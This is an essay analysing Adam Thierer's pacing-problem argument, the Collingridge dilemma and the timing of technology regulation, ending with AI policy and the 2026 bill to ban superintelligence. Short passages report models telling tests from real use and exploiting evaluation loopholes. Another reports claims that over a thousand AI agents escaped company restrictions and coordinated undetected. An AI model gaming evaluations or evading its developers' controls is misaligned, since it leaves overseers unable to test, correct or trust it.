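# Adam Thierer on the Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technology Governance

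## The 2018 essay and its explanation of why law falls behind

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than laws and regulations can adapt. In August 2018 the American policy analyst Adam Thierer published an essay about it on the Technology Liberation Front, a group blog with the stated aim of "keeping politicians' hands off the 'net and everything else related to technology". He tied the pacing problem to two older ideas. One is the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change early on, but its harms become known only once change is expensive and slow. The other is technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines social change. He used all three ideas to argue against restricting new technologies in advance and for looser kinds of oversight.

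Thierer was then a senior fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. He spent 12 years there before moving in 2022 to the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington. His staff biography, R Street Institute's *Adam Thierer*, lists earlier posts at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Adam Smith Institute, and books including *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) and *Evasive Entrepreneurs and the Future of Governance* (2020). He now writes often about AI. In September 2026 he and a colleague attacked a bill in Congress to ban superintelligent systems, in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

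The August essay is a sequel to "The Pacing Problem and the Future of Technology Regulation", which Thierer published on 9 August 2018 at The Bridge, a Mercatus commentary site, and reposted on the Technology Liberation Front (2018). The earlier essay contains nearly all his evidence that law is falling behind. The sequel covers the earlier essay's three causes in a line or two each, then discusses Collingridge and determinism. Both essays rely on a law review article, then forthcoming, that he wrote with Jennifer Skees and Ryan Hagemann.

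### The vocabulary

Hard law means enforceable statutes, regulations and treaties. In the United States it comes from both the federal government and the states, and federal law can override state law (preemption). Soft law means expectations that nobody can enforce directly. Thierer (2022) lists several forms of it in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, including industry codes of conduct, technical standards, private certification, agency guidance and "sandboxes", which are supervised trials under relaxed rules.

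Thierer prefers permissionless innovation as the default, meaning that people may try new technologies without prior approval and society deals with problems as they appear. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he defines as the belief that an innovation should be restricted until its developers can prove it will do no harm. Weaker versions of the principle hold only that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying protective measures, and a person can accept those without wanting every inventor to bear the burden of proof. In 2022 Thierer allowed exceptions to permissionless innovation, accepting precaution where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb".

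Anticipatory or upstream governance is the attempt to steer a technology while people are still developing it, before it is widely used. Its advocates worry about entrenchment, in which people, firms and other systems come to depend on a technology so much that changing it becomes expensive. Many of them work in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Thierer uses the STS label loosely, applying it to law professors and bioethicists too.

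### Where the idea came from

Thierer took his statement of the problem from Larry Downes, a lawyer and business consultant, who wrote in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period, while one that grows incrementally gains a little each time, so the gap between them eventually widens without limit, even if the law starts far ahead.

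Selby's (2010) review, *Larry Downes, The Laws of Disruption*, noted that Downes had coined the slogan a decade earlier, in a 1998 business book that listed the slow systems as "social, political, and economic" and left out the law. Selby admired Downes's account of the problem more than his remedies. For example, Downes wanted Congress to reverse the Digital Millennium Copyright Act but did not mention that the Senate had passed it unanimously.

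By 2011 Thierer had adopted the slogan as his own. In a post on the Technology Liberation Front blog, *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011), he called Downes "exactly right" and quoted an editorial in the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, whose writers regretted that China had let internet technology advance while regulation lagged. They wanted more vigorous control, while Thierer wanted governments to stop fighting the trend and adjust to it. Since they agreed about the lag but drew opposite policies from it, the lag alone doesn't establish that Thierer's policy is right.

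The term "pacing problem" comes from a more worried group of scholars. An applied ethics centre at Arizona State University funded a "Pacing Project" run by the legal scholar Gary Marchant and two colleagues. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collected the results. In his chapter, Marchant divided the problem into two parts. Legislators write laws as if technology stood still, and legal institutions have become slower to react. His example of the first is an American air pollution statute in which Congress tied the states' clean-up duties to a specific ozone standard, while also requiring the Environmental Protection Agency to keep that standard up to date. Once the agency revised the standard, the duties no longer made sense.

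Marchant's proposals included faster rulemaking, specialised courts, mandatory periodic reviews, and sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. He also suggested self-regulation, but most of his proposals were ways to make hard law faster. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), he said that government oversight traditionally looks at safety and efficacy, while new technologies raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside its scope. Faster rulemaking would not help an agency address these questions if it has no authority over them.

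Thierer's position is between Downes's and Marchant's, but closer to Downes's. He reports that Downes sees the problem as more of a "pacing benefit", and in the Bridge essay he calls that intuition generally sound because he thinks innovation is the main source of improvement in human lives. But he adds that policymakers will not give up all oversight of new technologies, and that nobody should want them to.

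### Three drivers

Thierer says the root cause is "combinatorial innovation", in which inventors combine building blocks such as microchips, sensors, wireless networks, cloud computing and machine learning in new ways. Each block keeps getting cheaper and better, so the number of affordable combinations grows. He attributes this to Moore's law, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's 1965 observation that computing power rises, and its relative cost falls, exponentially.

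He supports this with two price series. The price of data transit, which networks pay to carry traffic across the internet, fell from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, a factor of 60,000, or a halving roughly every 14 months. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell over two decades from more than $100 million to less than $1,000, a factor of at least 100,000 and also a halving about every 14 months. Thierer describes the genome figure as nearly three times faster than Moore's law, but by his own endpoints it was a little under twice as fast, if Moore's law means a doubling every two years.

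A more serious difficulty is that both series measure the speed of technology, while showing a lag also requires a measure of the speed of law. In the Bridge essay, Thierer gives no figures for how long Congress takes to pass a statute or an agency takes to finish a rule, or for whether either takes longer than it used to. Halving a price also doesn't double the number of legal questions. Cheap sequencing made genetic privacy a practical worry for millions of people, but a $100 genome would probably raise much the same worries as a $1,000 one. In 2022 Thierer did cite figures about law from the consultancy Deloitte, according to which 68 percent of federal regulations have never been updated and 17 percent have been updated only once. These are closer to what he needs, but they don't distinguish rules that are obsolete from rules that still work.

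The social driver is public demand for new technology. People often greet a new technology with alarm, which Thierer calls a "technopanic", then absorb it into their daily lives and expect better versions to follow. By that point, politicians find it very hard to take away. Thierer cites familiar cases such as smartphones, Uber and Airbnb but offers no measurements. The mechanism seems plausible, and it explains why regulators cannot easily undo a technology's spread, but not why they were late. A public that has come to depend on a product may equally demand rules for it.

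Thierer borrows two terms to explain the political driver. "Demosclerosis", from the journalist Jonathan Rauch, is a government's progressive loss of the ability to adapt. New programmes and rules accumulate, few ever go away, and the whole becomes less rational and less flexible. (Thierer credits the word to a 1999 book, but Rauch had been using it for years.) "Kludgeocracy", from the political scientist Steven Teles, describes how officials in such a government patch old problems with clumsy temporary fixes, which build up until hardly anyone can tell what the government is doing.

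Thierer cites regulators themselves as evidence. Michael Huerta, then head of the Federal Aviation Administration, said in a 2016 speech on drones that innovation moves "at the speed of imagination" and government at "the speed of government". The Department of Transportation warned that driverless cars might outpace its conventional procedures. Peter Marks of the Food and Drug Administration, asked about hundreds of rogue stem cell clinics, said the agency lacked the "bandwidth" to pursue them all at once. These statements show that officials feel the strain, but Marks was describing too few staff for too many offenders, a problem that a bigger budget would help with however fast the science moved.

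### The Microsoft case

Thierer's longest example is the antitrust suit against Microsoft. The Department of Justice sued in 1998, accusing the company of illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, including through tactics against rival web browsers, and later sought to break the company up. According to Thierer, the case dragged on, Firefox and Chrome became real competitors to Internet Explorer without help from regulators, and the government settled for far less than it had wanted because the market had changed faster than the case moved.

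The court entered its final judgment in November 2002, before Firefox 1.0 appeared in 2004 and Chrome in 2008, so neither browser can have pushed the government into settling. The breakup failed on legal grounds when the appeals court reversed the trial judge's order, and a new administration then chose not to try again. In *The Legacy of the Microsoft Case* (2021), a roundtable of lawyers and scholars in Antitrust, Andrew Gavil and Douglas Melamed both faulted the judge for ordering the breakup without a hearing on the remedy.

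The litigation also wasn't especially slow. It took two years from filing to the trial court's ruling and another year on appeal, which Leah Brannon, then a clerk at the appeals court, took as a sign that antitrust can keep pace even in a high-tech market. William Page called the two years "miraculous" and contrasted them with the government's suit against IBM, which lasted 13 years and came to nothing. The market did still move faster than the court, though, and Thierer leaves out that this helped Microsoft. To speed up the trial, the judge skipped a hearing on an early injunction, so Windows 98 shipped with Microsoft's browser built in. Netscape, the main rival browser, fell from more than 70 percent of web users in 1997 to less than 20 percent by the time the judge issued his findings of fact.

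A rival reading is that the lawsuit itself made room for competitors. Renata Hesse, who represented the Justice Department in the remedy phase, told the roundtable that constant scrutiny slowed Microsoft down and created openings for other companies. Brannon agreed, and gave the scrutiny more credit than the settlement terms, which she thought were weak. Gavil accepted that rivals probably got some room to compete, but said Microsoft had already fallen behind on the internet. Page, whose view is closest to Thierer's, doubted that anyone could establish a causal link, because online innovation was too strong for any one firm to hold back.

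Thatchenkery and Katila (2022), in *Innovation and profitability following antitrust intervention against a dominant platform*, studied firms selling infrastructure software to businesses, a field where Microsoft both owned the platform and competed. The study did not cover browsers. They compared markets where Microsoft had held a large share with markets where it had held a small one, before and after the antitrust intervention. Innovation rose more where Microsoft had been strong, especially among firms with small market shares. But their profits fell, and no more new firms entered than before. In a shorter account, Competition Policy International's *The Surprising Consequences of Antitrust Actions Against Big Tech*, they specify that patenting increased but the number of products reaching the market did not.

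The economist Carl Shapiro was harsher, judging that the settlement stopped the illegal conduct but did nothing significant to restore competition. Colorado's attorney general quoted him in a speech, *Lessons from Microsoft* (2025), while litigating a similar case against Google. What the suit achieved is therefore open to dispute, but there is little support for the claim that the market had made it pointless, which is what Thierer needs the example to show.

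### The argument in steps

With the Bridge essay supplying the opening premise, the argument of the August essay runs roughly like this:

1. Technology is outrunning law, because tools combine and get cheaper, the public will not give them up, and government has lost much of its ability to adapt.
2. Many scholars respond, in the spirit of Collingridge, that society should act early, while a technology is still easy to change.
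3. Such early action is usually the precautionary principle under a gentler name. Its advocates either leave the details blank or propose agencies that would restrict technologies over harms that are still hypothetical.
4. Technology is nonetheless no unstoppable force. It drives social change and also responds to social pressure, and governments can use it to extend their own power.
5. Governance is therefore shifting from hard law towards soft law, and society will adapt as it has before.

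Thierer discusses AI in the essay only through proposals he regards as precautionary. He quotes a 2014 call in *Slate* to regulate it "early and often", and names an "Artificial Intelligence Development Act", a "National Algorithmic Technology Safety Administration" and a "Federal Robotics Commission" as examples of the permission-based regulation he opposes. He complains that his opponents rarely provide a detailed blueprint, but he leaves his own to his article with Skees and Hagemann. He ends by predicting that technology and society will keep finding new balances and that people will "muddle through".

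## The Collingridge dilemma and the question of when to act

Thierer's closing prediction, that people will muddle through, assumes they can still correct a technology once its faults appear. David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote on technology policy from the late 1970s to the early 1990s, thought a technology was often hardest to correct at that point. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) he argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know that it does or will do harm, and they must be able to change it. They lack that knowledge early in the technology's life, and by the time they gain it they can no longer make the change.

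*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) states Collingridge's argument as a formal dilemma, which Collingridge himself never did. A society can try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, or it can react to them as they unfold. Prediction fails because early forecasts are unreliable. If society waits to react, the technology has become rigid by the time it is developed. Collingridge called these the prediction horn and the control horn, and used the car as his example. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. By 1980 the harms were obvious, but the car had become very hard to change.

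Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge’s dilemma and technoscience*, point out that Collingridge never specifies what counts as "early" or "late", which makes it hard for a legislator to tell whether there is still time to act.

### Why late control costs so much

In the Collingridge dilemma, established technologies are hard to control mainly because they become entrenched. Collingridge attributed this entrenchment to technologies' dependence on one another. Replacing the petrol engine, for instance, also means replacing filling stations, refineries and much of what mechanics know.

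Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed Collingridge's work and found that people who cite the dilemma rarely engage with the rest of it. Collingridge argued that competition narrows the choice of designs, because rival firms or countries that expect the same future will race to perfect one design and stop exploring others. He also faulted experts, whose technical advice he thought tended to be over-optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the large organisations and governments that commission most of it.

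Large scale makes the problem worse. Collingridge studied system-built tower blocks, nuclear power, large irrigation schemes in developing countries and the American space shuttle. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, high capital costs and a need for specialised infrastructure. These features can make a technology cheaper once it is running, but they also make a bad decision slow and expensive to undo.

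Planners can create the demand that justifies a large system. In what Collingridge called the hedging circle, energy planners assume high growth in demand to guard against a shortage, and build power stations to match. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, so the forecast comes true. The planners worry about the consequences of a shortage but overlook those of choosing the wrong system.

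### Making mistakes cheap

Collingridge followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable. He did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma, and asked how to limit the damage from mistakes. He called a decision corrigible if people can discover a mistake in it quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage that they can repair quickly and at little expense.

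In practice, flexibility means keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, it means choosing the option with low fixed costs, since abandoning it wastes less money. For example, a utility that needs 1,000 megawatts could build one large plant or twenty 50-megawatt plants. If a design fault appears after the third small plant, the utility can stop with 150 megawatts built, whereas it would have to repair the large plant or write it off. Building small gives up economies of scale, however, and Collingridge admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

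The weak point in Collingridge's approach is deciding how much to spend on flexibility. Croy objects that no developer can spend everything on finding and fixing errors, and that choosing a sensible amount requires some idea of how frequent and severe the errors will be. In 1908, nobody could have predicted air pollution from cars or estimated the cost of monitoring it. Collingridge's approach therefore requires some of the foresight that he says people don't have.

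Croy responds to the dilemma by treating foresight as a matter of degree. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908. He would therefore ask only that developers include some options that can be corrected later among those they pursue. This weaker requirement seems sensible. Liebert and Schmidt worry that Collingridge's criteria, if people took them seriously, could stop new technologies from being developed.

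### Is it the pacing problem again?

Thierer writes that the dilemma is "in a sense" just "a restatement of the pacing problem", with more stress on social drivers and an implicit solution, which is to control technologies while they are young. But the two problems are different, because passing laws faster would not help legislators foresee a technology's effects or make an entrenched technology easier to replace. Even if a legislature could have passed a well-drafted statute overnight in 1908, it would not have known what a statute on cars should forbid. Today, such a legislature could ban petrol engines by tomorrow morning, but it could not replace them by then.

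Law can also lag behind technology without the Collingridge dilemma, as when a harm is well known and easy to remedy but the legislature is deadlocked. But the two problems make each other worse, because a slow government lets the years pass when change would have been easy.

Thierer finds the implicit solution in writers such as the bioethicist Wendell Wallach and the legal scholar Nathan Cortez. In *A Dangerous Master*, Wallach argues that managing a technology upstream is "certainly better" than regulating it after it has become entrenched or something has gone badly wrong. Cortez writes that new technologies can benefit from "decisive, well-timed regulation" and even from early intervention. Thierer says that Wallach is basically restating Collingridge, but the passage he quotes covers only the difficulty of controlling an entrenched technology and omits the problem that an early regulator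 may not know what to prevent. In these passages, neither writer asks developers to prove their products harmless first, which is what Thierer means by the precautionary principle.

Collingridge's own remedy is closer to Thierer's than Thierer acknowledges. Collingridge drew heavily on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, whose best-known article is "The Science of Muddling Through" (1959). Lindblom recommended small changes to the status quo, with the affected parties continually adjusting to one another, to protect against the worst errors of central planning. Genus and Stirling infer that a government following Collingridge would avoid subsidising favoured technologies or trying to pick winners, and Thierer could accept this as well as Lindblom's recommendations.

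Thierer could not accept the rest of Collingridge's argument. Collingridge held that society should avoid decisions it can't take incrementally, which would count against some large, inflexible technologies that private firms are eager to build. He also thought that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto", whereas permissionless innovation gives nobody outside the firm a veto. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to identify the affected groups or give the weaker ones real influence, and that small steps are poorly suited to a problem like climate change, which requires fast and broad change.

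### Technologies that societies did control

Many societies have controlled dangerous technologies, which would have been impossible if the dilemma were as strict as Collingridge's wording suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), the environmental lawyer Edward Parson reviewed about forty years of experience, mostly with environmental and safety risks. For each kind of risk, he asked separately how much people knew about it and how much power they had to act.

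Regulators could manage ordinary pollution because new machines often cause familiar kinds of harm. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements," Parson writes, so regulators could understand the emissions from a new engine without waiting to see how people would use it. Even so, Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before anyone began to clean them up, though the rules eventually caught up. Parson counts this as a success only if the environment is resilient enough to recover in the meantime.

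Nuclear power is a harder test, because Collingridge thought it was the strongest example of the dilemma. Engineers could not calculate the risk of a rare accident with any confidence. But there were few plants, technically competent organisations ran them, and the public dreaded an accident so much that hardly anyone opposed strict safety rules. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 has a projected death toll of zero. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the accident and is projected to cause roughly 4,000 early deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson concedes that the nuclear rules may require too many costly precautions, and that the risks from waste and weapons remain unresolved.

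This complicates Collingridge's warning that large, concentrated systems are the hardest to correct, since Parson found that concentration made them easier to supervise. Both can be right, because a hundred reactors are easier to inspect than a million garages, but a country that gets much of its electricity from those reactors will find it hard to give them up.

Parson found that the dilemma was most severe where the harm came from a previously unknown mechanism, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons destroy ozone. It was also severe where the harm depended on how people would respond to the technology, and where the technology had no clear boundary. He puts AI in this last group. The term covers many different activities, so a rule aimed at "AI" may apply to harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

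When waiting is too risky, Parson recommends acting earlier and more broadly than the evidence strictly supports, with controls that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect. He concedes that this would shift some power from elected politicians to technical experts.

### Regulating now or regulating later

In 2018 Will Rinehart, writing on the same blog as Thierer, suggested that the pacing problem might really be a problem of uncertainty. He borrowed the idea of a real option from the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A company deciding whether to build a factory can't fully recover the cost or be sure of the payoff, but it has some choice about when to build. It may do better to wait a year and see how demand develops, even if the factory looks profitable today. Rinehart argued that regulation is similar. Its benefits are uncertain, governments can choose when to act,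 and they seldom repeal rules. Even when they do, the effects on the industry may last. On this view, a government is always choosing between regulating now and deferring the decision.

The analogy leaves out a difference Collingridge would have insisted on. A factory may cost about the same next year, but an entrenched technology becomes more expensive to control every year, so a decision to wait can be as hard to reverse as a decision to act.

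A small calculation combines the two kinds of irreversibility. The numbers are illustrative and come from neither Rinehart nor Collingridge. Let *p* be the chance that a technology will do serious harm. If the government waits and the harm arrives, society suffers damage *h* before control, then spends *K* to control a technology it has come to depend on. If the government acts early and the technology would have been harmless, a permanent rule forfeits benefits worth *B*. A repealable rule forfeits only a smaller amount, *b*, before repeal, and repeal costs *r*. For simplicity, assume an early rule fully prevents the harm. Each policy's expected regret is the loss if it is the wrong choice, multiplied by the chance that it is.

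With *p* = 0.1, *h* = 20, *B* = 10, *b* = 2 and *r* = 1, the results are:

| Policy | Expected regret | If *K* = 30 | If *K* = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | *p*(*h* + *K*) | 5 | 17 |
| Permanent early rule | (1 − *p*)*B* | 9 | 9 |
| Repealable early rule | (1 − *p*)(*b* + *r*) | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Waiting is better than a permanent rule when the cost of late control, *K*, is fairly low, but once *K* passes 70, even a permanent rule is better than waiting. The repealable rule is the best option in both columns, but only if the government will actually repeal it when it proves unnecessary. At *K* = 30, waiting is better than the repealable rule if the chance of such a repeal is below about 63 percent.

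Rinehart's doubts about repeal therefore matter a great deal when entrenchment is moderate. Deloitte's figures on never-updated regulations partly support those doubts, and a sunset clause would ease them. They matter much less when entrenchment is severe, because even a rule that nobody repeals leads to a loss of only 9, compared with 17 for waiting.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main international survey of AI risks, describes a version of the same choice at the front, as an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems are improving rapidly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations.

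Collingridge worried about entrenched technologies, whereas Bengio and colleagues, like Rinehart, also worry about entrenched rules. They raise the possibility, not included in the table, that an early rule might fail. If the repealable rule prevented the harm only half the time, its expected regret would rise to 5.2 at *K* = 30, slightly worse than waiting. At *K* = 150 it would be 11.2, still well below the 17 for waiting.

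Their evidence suggests that AI is quickly becoming entrenched. By February 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and AI had been adopted faster than the personal computer was. But adoption was very uneven, with more than half the population using AI in some countries and probably under 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Bengio and colleagues also report that testing models before release has become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. This weakens the case for waiting. A real option is valuable because its holder can learn more before deciding, and a government learns less from each year of delay if tests are becoming less reliable.

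Governments could use the waiting time to prepare. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want them to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the capacity to regulate it competently later. Bullock (2026) presents this as an alternative both to industry self-regulation through soft law and to making developers prove their systems safe. In the table's terms, governments would wait while reducing *h* and *K*. According to the Institute for Law & AI's summary of the essay, also titled *Radical Optionality*, building that capacity will take years, so governments can't put it off until transformative systems exist. Better information and legal powers would help a regulator act sooner, but would do less to address the reliance on the technology that firms and households had developed in the meantime.

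### The bill to ban superintelligence

A much more forceful proposal reached Congress in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released the text on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

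The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), defines this as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The definition also includes systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress.

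The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their systems had broken into other companies' systems. It also describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get round the company's restrictions, and says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this. The sponsors fear that AI could help people make biological weapons, and they say all three companies promised to halt or delay work if safeguards fell behind but did nothing meaningful to back up the promise. These claims concern harms that have begun to show, so they answer part of Thierer's 2018 complaint that his opponents regulate against the hypothetical, though they don't establish how likely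 the far larger catastrophe is.

Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman replied on 28 September in an R Street Institute commentary. They call the bill a plan for "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation" and predict it would severely damage innovation, economic growth, national security and free speech. They also argue that it contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals to fund public programmes from AI profits, because holding the industry back would leave the government less to collect. That is a fair point about his programme as a whole, but it is irrelevant to whether superintelligence is dangerous. A voter could consistently want a smaller, safer industry and a public share of its profits.

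Their economic argument is stronger. They cite a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on building AI between 2025 and 2032, one of the largest private infrastructure investments since the railways. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, made a similar case when the sponsors announced the bill, listing faster medical breakthroughs, higher productivity and lower costs for families among the benefits at stake. The investment and these benefits raise *B*, the loss from an unnecessary ban. But spending on that scale also raises *K*, because every new data centre adds to the money and jobs that depend on continued growth. A government that thinks it may later have to restrict AI therefore has some reason to decide before the money is spent.

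Thierer had made a more general argument in June, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He wrote that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for far-reaching political control, and that the argument is always the same. He may be right, but governments have sometimes heeded such calls with good results. Civil aviation and nuclear power, which Parson counts among the safest technologies, both operate under strict controls.

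The bill's pause and its ban also need separate treatment. The pause ends only when the new department has its rules in place, so although it resembles a repealable rule, a slow department could prolong it for years. Thierer and Thielman call it "indeterminate", and a fixed expiry date would meet much of that objection. The ban is a permanent rule, which makes sense only if delaying control would be extremely harmful. Its sponsors believe it would be, because nobody could count on correcting a system able to overpower its makers. Thierer accepts precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm. With *K* that large, whether the ban is justified depends almost entirely on *p*, and Collingridge doubted that anyone could estimate *p* early enough to help.

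## Whether law must fall behind technology

Choosing between early and late regulation assumes that law can change a technology's course, which a strict technological determinist would deny. In the August 2018 Technology Liberation Front essay, Thierer takes his definition of determinism from the STS scholar Sally Wyatt. She separates the claim that technology develops independently of society from the claim that it determines social change. She thinks the second claim matters more. Social constructivists instead hold that social and cultural forces determine how technology changes.

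Thierer thinks history refutes the strict form of either view. He calls himself a soft determinist, a term he takes from the historian Merritt Roe Smith. Soft determinists believe that technology drives social change but also "responds discriminatingly to social pressures", whereas hard determinists see it as an autonomous force, free of any social constraint.

Thierer adds that technology strengthens governments as well as the people who want to escape them. He cites an unpublished 2009 manuscript in which his Mercatus colleague, the economist Tyler Cowen, noted that modern transport and communications did much to make the big governments of the 20th century possible. Thierer therefore warns fellow libertarians that the pacing problem is not a "one-way ratchet" towards freedom from the state.

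Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, give newer examples of the same effect. Police have used thermal imaging to measure the heat inside a home and GPS trackers to follow cars, and car rental companies now use trackers to catch customers who drive outside permitted areas. Rules once too expensive to enforce are now cheap to enforce, so the power to govern can grow with the technology.

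### From soft determinism to a losing race

Thierer comes closest to saying that law must fall behind technology when he quotes the legal scholar Konstantinos Stylianou. Stylianou argues that some technologies, such as the internet, are so disruptive that they cause certain changes whatever else happens. He concludes that traditional legislation can hardly ever catch up, and that the chase between law and technology "will probably always tip in favor of technology". Thierer admits that this may sound like hard determinism, but he considers it a softer kind because it depends on the characteristics of particular technologies.

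Stylianou's conclusion doesn't follow from soft determinism. On Smith's definition, technology responds to social pressures, and law is one of them. To show that law nearly always loses, Thierer would have to show that it is much weaker than other pressures, such as consumer demand, and the definition gives no reason to think so. Stylianou's premise is also narrower than his conclusion, because most technologies are not like the internet. American drug companies, for example, can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed evidence that it is safe.

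Thierer himself concludes, more modestly, that some technologies are weakening governments' ability to control many newer sectors by traditional means. A soft determinist can believe that, but has to show it for each sector.

In *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), published by Technology Liberation Front, Will Rinehart also questions the idea of a race. He argues that innovation is "rate limited by society's ability to adapt", since a technology spreads only as fast as people can absorb it. He thinks people worry about the pacing problem partly because they treat technology as an outside force that can leap ahead of society. But Apple developed the iPhone to build on the success of the iPod, and people queued for days to buy one. If Rinehart is right, Downes exaggerates the gap between exponential technology and incremental society, because legislators mostly have to deal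 with the products people use, not everything engineers could build.

The gap may still be wide. A household can start using a free chatbot in an afternoon, while a legislature may need years to pass a law about chatbots.

### Law as one of the things that shape technology

Sheila Jasanoff, the founder of Harvard's STS programme, rejects the view that law simply follows science and technology. Her *Making Order* (2007) lists "law lag" as one of five common accounts of how law and science are related. Four come mainly from members and critics of the legal profession. The fifth, co-production, comes from STS and holds that law and science jointly shape what a society accepts as true and how it thinks people should behave.

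Jasanoff returned to the subject in lectures at Oxford in November 2025. According to the abstract in the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, the view that facts and artefacts come first and norms afterwards "profoundly misrepresents" how law, science and technology are related. Part of her reason, which she explains in *Law, Science, and Technology*, is that law shapes how people understand proof, ownership of inventions and acceptable risk. An inventor therefore works under legal rules that existed before the invention.

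Two cases support her. Germany outlawed destructive research on embryos in 1990, eight years before scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells. In the United States, Congress passed statutes in 1996 and 1998 that limited websites' liability for what their users post. Crootof and Ard credit these laws with helping to make today's online platforms possible. The second case is awkward for Thierer, because the internet is his model of permissionless innovation.

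Even a law passed early may not fit later technology. Congress was thinking of websites that host other people's words when it wrote the 1996 statute, so courts have to work out how it applies to a chatbot that composes its own.

### Several problems under one name

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects that the metaphor of a race treats law and technology as two things at measurable stages of progress. She accepts that new technologies often cause legal trouble, but asks what kind of trouble it is. Many cause none, and nobody needed a new statute for the electric can opener. Problems arise when a technology makes new conduct possible, and she finds four types:

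- People may want a special law to ban, restrict or encourage the new conduct.
- Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies to it.
- An existing rule may cover too much or too little.
- A rule may rest on a premise that is no longer true.

These problems call for different remedies. A legislature that takes too long to write a special law is lagging in the ordinary sense. But a single court ruling may clear up an uncertain rule, and an obsolete rule may only need repealing.

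Crootof and Ard divide the field into three questions: what the law is, what it should be and who should decide. For example, a speed limit written for human drivers may or may not apply to a driverless car. Whether it should apply depends on its purpose, since a driverless car may not need an allowance for slow human reactions but still burns more fuel at high speed. A court, a legislature and a road safety agency could each claim to be the right body to decide. Crootof and Ard consider true lags exceptions because general rules already cover most new products. The inventor of the first "thingamabob", for instance, still can't legally hit anyone with it. But they support this with examples and don't count cases, so they haven't measured how rare lags are, just as Thierer hasn't measured whether lags are growing.

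They argue more convincingly that political power affects how quickly law responds. The health risks of leaded petrol were known by the 1920s, yet industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years. By contrast, Congress legislated on deepfakes (realistic fake videos) about a year after most people first heard of them, requiring intelligence officials to warn it of any that foreigners aimed at American elections. A better explanation for this difference is that deepfakes threatened politicians, while lead harmed a scattered public. The speed of the technology can't explain it, since AI was changing much faster than petrol.

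The choice of default matters for the same reason. If new products are legal until someone proves harm, the victims, who are often poor or dispersed, have to organise. If products need approval first, the burden falls on a company with money and a strong motive to get a mistaken ban lifted. Crootof and Ard see this as an advantage of precaution, which they admit also has victims, such as patients who die waiting for a good drug.

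### Who benefits from the belief that law must lose

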